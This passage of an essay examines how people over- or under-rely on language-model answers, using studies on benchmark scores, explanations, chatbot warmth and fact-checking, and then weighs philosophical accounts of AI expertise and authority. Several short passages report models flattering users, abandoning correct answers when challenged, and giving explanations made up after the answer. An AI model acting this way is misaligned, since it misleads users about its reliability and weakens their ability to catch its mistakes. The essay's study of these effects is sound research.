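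The staff's wrong belief about handwriting causes the problem, not the strong model's ability. If they knew the model read handwriting badly and didn't give it the charts, they would get 882 right answers and 18 mistakes. The strong model would then be the better choice however harmful a mistake was, as long as either model was worth using. A better benchmark score therefore makes a model riskier only if it leads people to use the model for tasks it does badly.

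### Does it help to tell people the score?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people were told a language model's benchmark score and researchers measured how often they then followed its right and wrong answers. The nearest evidence is about older systems, which gave advice in fixed forms, such as a yes-or-no prediction, rather than in conversation. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Yin and others, from 2019 and 2021, in which people relied more on systems that the researchers described as more accurate. Jones and colleagues found no study of persuasion by language models that had varied the model's stated or observed accuracy.

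Even an accurate score would help only with calibration, because it applies equally to every answer. And if the model gets only 80% of the clinic's own questions right, a nurse who believes the published score of 90% will trust the model's answers too much.

Separate scores for each kind of task would be more useful than one overall score. In the example above, scores of 98% for diagnoses and 60% for handwriting would correct the staff's mistaken belief, while the overall 94.2% would reinforce it.

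A confidence figure for each answer can in principle also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing such figures improved people's calibration but not the accuracy of their decisions. People could not tell which answers with the same figure were right. As with matched wording, they needed some other source of knowledge to do better than the system.

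### Explanations for and against

Palod and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

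Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's full reasoning. The other three saw a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
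| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgement. The table doesn't support the claim about reasoning traces. People who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as the group that saw two-sided explanations.

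The researchers also write that full reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with no explanation. But false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers (47.3%) and lowest in the group that saw both sides (40.9%). Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four points. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is at least about nine points either way. The apparent advantage of two-sided explanations on wrong answers could therefore also be chance.

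People judged the value of the explanations poorly. Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, the highest share for any kind of explanation, and the full reasoning in 56.5%, the lowest. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after DeepSeek R1's answer was fixed, so it couldn't show how R1 had reached that answer.

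### Friendly wording and the habit of checking

People in most of these experiments had to judge the answer without looking anything up. In practice a nurse can search the web, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how much this helps. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

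Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on who they were. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

Participants checked ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Their suspicion helped when the chatbot was wrong, but it also made them reject many right answers. Those rejections are the clearest evidence of underreliance in these experiments.

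Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same facts as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly phrases. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. But when the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

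Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, increasing overreliance and perhaps reducing underreliance. When the chatbot was right, warmth increased the odds of agreement by a factor of about 1.9, although this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no detectable effect on how often people chose the right answer. With four options, someone who rejects one wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

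Jones and colleagues found something similar with flattery. When the assistant flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who visited other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI may have helped people accept correct answers without helping them notice wrong ones.

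### Comparing the remedies

A remedy that makes people more suspicious of every answer will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Palod and colleagues describe research by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced reliance on wrong answers without improving people's ability to rely on right ones. A good remedy has to reduce reliance on wrong answers without also reducing reliance on right ones.

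Wording that matches the model's confidence can help people tell when to trust a fluent answer, because the model's confidence contains information about which answers are right. This is the most promising remedy here, but the evidence from Steyvers and colleagues is about how confident people felt rather than what they did. The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

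A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support for showing people sources and inconsistencies. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources work best if people open them, but few did in the experiment on warmth, where links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even irrelevant or invented ones, so sources that people don't read may increase overreliance.

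Inconsistencies help readers spot wrong answers only when they are visible and more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A model that makes the same mistake every time won't contradict itself, and a careful reader might reject a right answer because of a small error in its explanation.

Arguments for and against an answer may help in both directions, but they can cost more time than they save. Suppose the clinic's staff accepted answers at the rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and the model got 900 of 1,000 questions right. With the full reasoning, staff would reject 46 of the 100 wrong answers and 225 of the right ones. With both sides of the argument, they would reject 53 wrong answers and 291 right ones. They would have to look into 73 more answers to catch 7 more mistakes, or about ten for each. This would be worthwhile for drug doses but probably not for appointment letters.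 (The staff would presumably accept more answers if they knew the model was usually right.)

Feedback has the strongest experimental evidence of changing what people do, but it changed their trust in the assistant as a whole. To learn where a model is weak, staff need to see how often it gets each kind of question wrong, which takes more than a handful of answers.

### Stronger models make fewer mistakes to learn from

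None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. Steyvers and colleagues used three models from 2022 to 2024, the work on human generalization used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the experiment on explanations used DeepSeek R1. GPT-4.1, used for the warm and neutral chatbots, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, used as the assistants, are also several generations old. The benefit of matched wording, the effects of warmth and reasoning traces, and the difference between people with and without feedback remain untested on current models.

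People's habits have probably changed less than the models have, so a long explanation may still seem more convincing than a short one. But in many of these experiments at least half of the answers were wrong, and current models are wrong much less often on most questions. When mistakes are rare, people who accept every answer are usually right, and careful readers do only slightly better.

People also learn more slowly from feedback when mistakes are rare. If a model is right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a nurse who checks its first 34 answers has about an even chance of finding no mistakes. She would then have good reason to trust the model, but no idea where it fails. Her clinic could speed up her training with questions the model is known to get wrong, but it should mix in plenty that the model gets right, or she may learn to reject correct answers too.

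## Is accurate performance enough to make a model an expert?

A nurse who has checked 34 of a model's answers and found no mistakes may start to call it an expert. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. Whoever answers a domain's questions correctly far more often than most people is an expert in that domain.
2. Some language models answer medical questions correctly far more often than most people.

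If both premises are true, those models are medical experts. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise, but whether the second is true depends on which questions count. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the models alone named a relevant condition about twice as often as people without a chatbot, but they were only somewhat better at choosing the right course of action. "Far more often" therefore fits the result for naming conditions much better than the result for choosing what to do, at least for those 2024 models.

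### What a layperson can find out about an expert

A layperson usually can't check the second premise by marking the answers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered the same difficulty with human specialists who disagree, and identified five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the specialists' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a very similar list of questions to policy makers.

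A benchmark score most resembles a track record, because it measures how often past answers were right. But Goldman had in mind records that a layperson can check. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A nurse who reads that a model scored 90% hasn't seen it get anything right. She is relying on the testers, much as a patient relies on the medical board that issued a doctor's licence, so for her the score is partly a credential. It is a weaker credential than a licence, which also requires supervised practice and which the board can take away.

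The other three kinds of evidence help less with models than with doctors. A model can give fluent arguments for a wrong answer. Agreement counts for most when experts reached their views independently, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and often fail on the same questions. As for interests, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) counts freedom from economic pressure among the possible advantages of AI systems, but the company that trained the model and chose which scores to publish is under that pressure.

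### Knowing more than most people

Goldman's definition of an expert is stricter than the first premise. He requires experts to have more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also know a substantial body of truths, because avoiding a few popular errors in a subject that everyone gets wrong doesn't make someone an expert. Finally, they must be able to use what they know to answer new questions correctly.

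*What do experts know* objects to defining expertise by comparison with other people. An undergraduate who has taken one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people but isn't a chemistry expert. The essay considers raising the requirement to the 99.99th percentile. In a country of 10 million people, that would count about 1,000 people as experts on every subject, including subjects that nobody there understands. Goldman's fixed threshold avoids this result, though he admits the threshold is very vague.

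Adding his two conditions makes the first premise more plausible and the second harder to support. The model has to answer new questions, so a score that may include leaked questions is weaker evidence. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are excellent evidence that models can answer new questions in mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence in medicine.

Goldman also described a weaker kind of expert, who knows the state of the evidence in a field and what leading researchers think of it. A model that accurately reports cardiologists' views of a drug could qualify even if it couldn't judge a new trial. Many exam questions require only this weaker kind of expertise.

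Requiring beliefs raises a further difficulty, since philosophers dispute whether models have any. Lange would rather give up accounts that require beliefs than his strong intuition that AI systems already serve as authorities. That is a little hasty, because a sceptic could keep the requirement and reject the intuition. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would replace "has true beliefs" with something like "can be counted on for true answers".

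### Does an expert have to understand?

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the first premise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities. They argue that expertise requires understanding, and that AI systems lack both the understanding and the abilities. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, argues that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding, but that people can use AI to increase their own.

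Functionalists reply that understanding consists in being able to do certain things. A doctor who understands kidney disease can explain why a dose is too high, predict what would happen if the patient's kidneys got worse, and notice when the usual rule doesn't apply. If a model lacks understanding, it may fail at some of these tasks, and a broad enough test will reveal the failures. If it never fails at any of them, patients are no worse off for its lack of understanding. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They hold that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

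This is a good reply to the claim that experts must, by definition, understand their subject. But no real test covers every case, and understanding is one of the main reasons we expect a doctor to be right in untested cases. Models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it, so a model's score is weaker evidence about untested cases than the same score from a doctor. A functionalist can accept this and still deny that an expert needs some inner quality beyond accurate performance.

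Ferrario and colleagues do allow that a person and an AI system can together form a hybrid that is an expert, if the person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking. The clinical officers in Nairobi, whose records improved with AI Consult, might be an example. But in the Oxford trial, people using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. Presumably they hadn't successfully adopted it. Unless the theory has a criterion for successful adoption other than good results, accuracy will still be what makes the hybrid an expert.

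### Knowledge that specialists don't write down

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models lack the tacit knowledge that specialists pick up from one another, mostly in conversation. One example is an early type of gas laser. People who built it from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. They could do this without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation appeared in the literature only later.

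Collins and Thorne's main example is a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard method of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it "professionally done". The physicists still decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgements by talking within small, closed groups, which models can't join.

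A functionalist would answer that it doesn't matter how someone learned to make a judgement if the judgement is good. A model could look up the author's record and see which papers cite one another. Collins and Thorne concede that models might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they object that statistics would also screen out radical new ideas. Researchers could test this by giving physicists and models the same unfamiliar papers, including some odd ones that later proved right, and comparing their choices.

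Collins and Thorne also expect models to learn from speech before long, and they can imagine one picking up physics from a group of physicists. It would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but by their account so does Collins, after 45 years among those physicists. The obstacle they describe is therefore a lack of the right experience, which is not unique to machines.

They go too far in attributing models' apparent gains in understanding to changes in what people have written or corrected by hand. Nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP before models did. But a program could check that proof, whereas no program can determine which strange paper deserves a week of a physicist's time. The objection is most convincing when applied to benchmarks. Items with agreed answers come mostly from the settled parts of a field, where specialists have already written down much of what they know.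 A high score on such items is poor evidence of expertise in the unsettled parts, where tacit knowledge matters most.

### Who answers for a mistake?

The philosopher Christian Quast argued in 2018 that expertise is essentially a service relation between experts and their clients. If so, a system could know a great deal of medicine without being a medical expert. Fookeer's *Can There Be True Artificial Experts in a Given Area?* applies Quast's account to AI and suggests that the repeated limitations of AI systems may reflect what it means to be an expert. But the failures of older systems don't show that the concept of an expert excludes machines.

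Responsibility is a better reason why the social role might matter. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, point out that professionals vouch for their results and have to make amends when something goes wrong. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that we can trust, in the full sense, only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. We can depend on a thermometer, for example, but we don't feel betrayed when it breaks. Pakarinen and Huising (2025), in *Relational Expertise*, go further, holding that people generate, apply and recognise expertise through their interactions. On their view, AI becomes part of a profession's network rather than a replacement for it.

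The usual reply is that experts can exist without recognition. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives the examples of unrecognised geniuses, who are competent but lack the reputation, and charlatans, who have only the reputation. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, likewise argues that an expert has to be trustworthy but can be an expert even if nobody trusts them.

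These replies refute the idea that reputation makes someone an expert, but they don't address responsibility. A retired surgeon with no patients still knows surgery, even though she is no longer accountable to anyone. A charlatan can sign for every treatment and pay damages when it fails without knowing any medicine. Responsibility therefore seems to be something we want from the people we hire in addition to knowledge, because it gives them a reason to be careful and gives an injured patient someone to turn to. A clinic can provide it by having a doctor sign off on the model's advice, whether or not the model counts as an expert.

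### Expert, instrument or authority?

Some philosophers defend trust in AI by comparing it to trust in human experts. They argue that patients reasonably trust specialists whose reasoning they can't follow, so patients may also reasonably trust an accurate AI system that they can't follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) rejects this analogy and denies that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople.

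Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections to that claim unsuccessful. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also noted that AI shares features with both, but concluded that our grounds for relying on it differ from our grounds for relying on either.

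An epistemic authority for someone is a source better placed than that person to know about a matter. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which also requires that the source be able and prepared to help, and that the person relying on it correctly believe all this. Authority is therefore relative to a person, whereas expertise requires a fixed level of knowledge. A second-year medical student may be an authority for a friend with a rash without being an expert, and a cardiologist, though an expert, may not be an authority for another cardiologist.

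Majszak and Sartori's claim is easier to defend than the original argument's conclusion, and it is probably all that clinical use requires. But it doesn't remove the worry about black boxes. Other doctors can question a doctor's reasoning, even though it may be opaque to the patient. Lange observes that experts share a framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasons, and that many AI systems lack anything similar.

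We normally have some evidence about whether the human experts we trust are reliable. Goldman imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. What we learn about a speaker can strengthen or destroy our reason to believe them. So even if the analogy holds, it supports trusting a model only to the extent that we have similar evidence about the model.

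### Kevin and the Ming vases

The first premise is also weak because someone can give right answers without doing the task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man named Kevin who correctly sorts a set of Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorized the labels of these vases. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In either case, he is highly accurate on this set but can't detect forgeries in general.

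Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model tries, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They don't assume that models have intentions. They suggest testing whether a model is trying by altering the question. For example, a model that is really calculating a heparin dose should give a new figure if the patient's weight doubles, but not if only the wording of the question changes.

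A model can do a task if it reliably succeeds whenever it tries under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular way of prompting it. A tester checks this by asking many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the answers that don't count as attempts, and calculating the success rate on the rest.

An ordinary benchmark asks each question in only one form, so it can't separate answers the model worked out from lucky or memorized ones. To do that, it would need at least two variants of each question, one with a change that affects the correct answer and one with a change that doesn't. Suppose the clinic tests a model on 100 dosing questions this way.

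| Answers | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 60 | 57 |
| Failed at least one check | 40 | 33 |
| All | 100 | 90 |

The benchmark score is 90%, but the success rate on genuine attempts is 57 out of 60, or 95%. The stricter method gives the higher figure because it discards 7 of the 10 mistakes. This is a drawback for measuring reliability. If a model gives a different dose when the nurse rewords her question, its answer fails a check, and the method discards it instead of counting it as a failure. Harding and Sharadin do warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. A benchmark that follows their method should therefore report how many answers it discarded.

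The requirement of "some set of background conditions" is also easy to meet. GPT-6.2 Astra would get credit for scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up, even if a customer had only the standard one. For practical purposes, Harding and Sharadin recommend fixing the conditions that users can't change and testing the model on questions like those it will be asked in use. Memorization may then be harmless. For example, an auction house could safely employ Kevin if it only ever handled vases he had seen. A clinic needs the more general ability because it sees new patients every day.

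### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the clinic accepts that its model is an authority. A doctor who disagrees with the model could let its answer replace her own reasons, a policy called preemption, or treat the answer as one strong reason among others. Linda Zagzebski and other philosophers have defended preemption for human authorities.

The argument that accurate performance is enough rests on track records. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 260, and the model will be right on 180 of those. If the doctor always follows the model, she will be right 900 times. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right only 850 times.

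Lange rejects preemption all the same. An authority can overlook something that the layperson knows, and an AI system's record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything. A doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained answer also loses her basis for noticing that something is wrong. He therefore wants AI answers to contribute to a user's reasons without replacing them. On his account, the user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

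- the question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise the user adopts the model's answer, so in practice this is fairly close to preemption with exceptions. The exceptions can still improve a doctor's results. Suppose that in 20 of the 260 disagreements she knows about an allergy that the model wasn't told about, and that she is right in 16 of them. Following her own judgement in just those 20 cases would raise her total from 900 to 912.

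Weighing the model's opinion against her own also changes how confident she should be, even when it doesn't change her decision. If the model's answer replaces her reasons, she should be 90% confident in it every time. If she weighs both opinions, she should be about 97% confident in the model's answer when they agree (720 of 740 cases) and 69% confident when they disagree (180 of 260). At 69%, she would still accept the model's answer, but she might order another test before giving a dangerous drug.

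Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities under his conditions. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, because they have gone through clinical validation and let doctors question unusual results.

### Two systems with the same record

Suppose systems A and B have each answered 900 of 1,000 similar cases correctly. A gives only its answer, while B also gives its reasons and can correct itself when someone points out an error. If only track records matter, the clinic's nurse should defer to both equally.

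On Lange's view she should treat them differently, because B's reasons help her see whether it missed something she knows. Suppose B's explanations reveal a false assumption in 40 of its 100 mistakes, for example that a patient has healthy kidneys. If she notices 20 of these mistakes and B corrects them, it will have 920 right answers. A may have made the same false assumptions, but she cannot see them. Marchal and colleagues similarly list falsifiability, alongside competence, among the grounds for trusting an AI system.

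B's tendency to change its answers when challenged could also do harm. If the nurse mistakenly challenges some of its right answers and it changes 30 of them, B will finish with 890 right, fewer than A. This is a realistic worry, since even asking "Are you sure?" has made models abandon correct answers. Before relying on B's corrections, the clinic should challenge a sample of its right and wrong answers and check whether it changes the wrong ones much more often.

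B's explanations are useful only if they reflect what its answers depend on. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning encourages people to see a model as superior and to defer to it. If B makes up a plausible explanation after it has reached an answer, the nurse may check B's answers less often than A's and catch fewer of B's mistakes.

If the explanations are accurate, a functionalist and a virtue epistemologist would both prefer B. The functionalist would say the original 1,000 cases were too narrow because they didn't test how each system responds to correction. The virtue epistemologist would say that explaining and correcting one's answers is part of understanding. B's advantage would be clearest when medicine changes, such as when a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug. The nurse could then infer little about A's next answer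 from its old record, but she could tell from B's explanation whether it was still using the old guideline.
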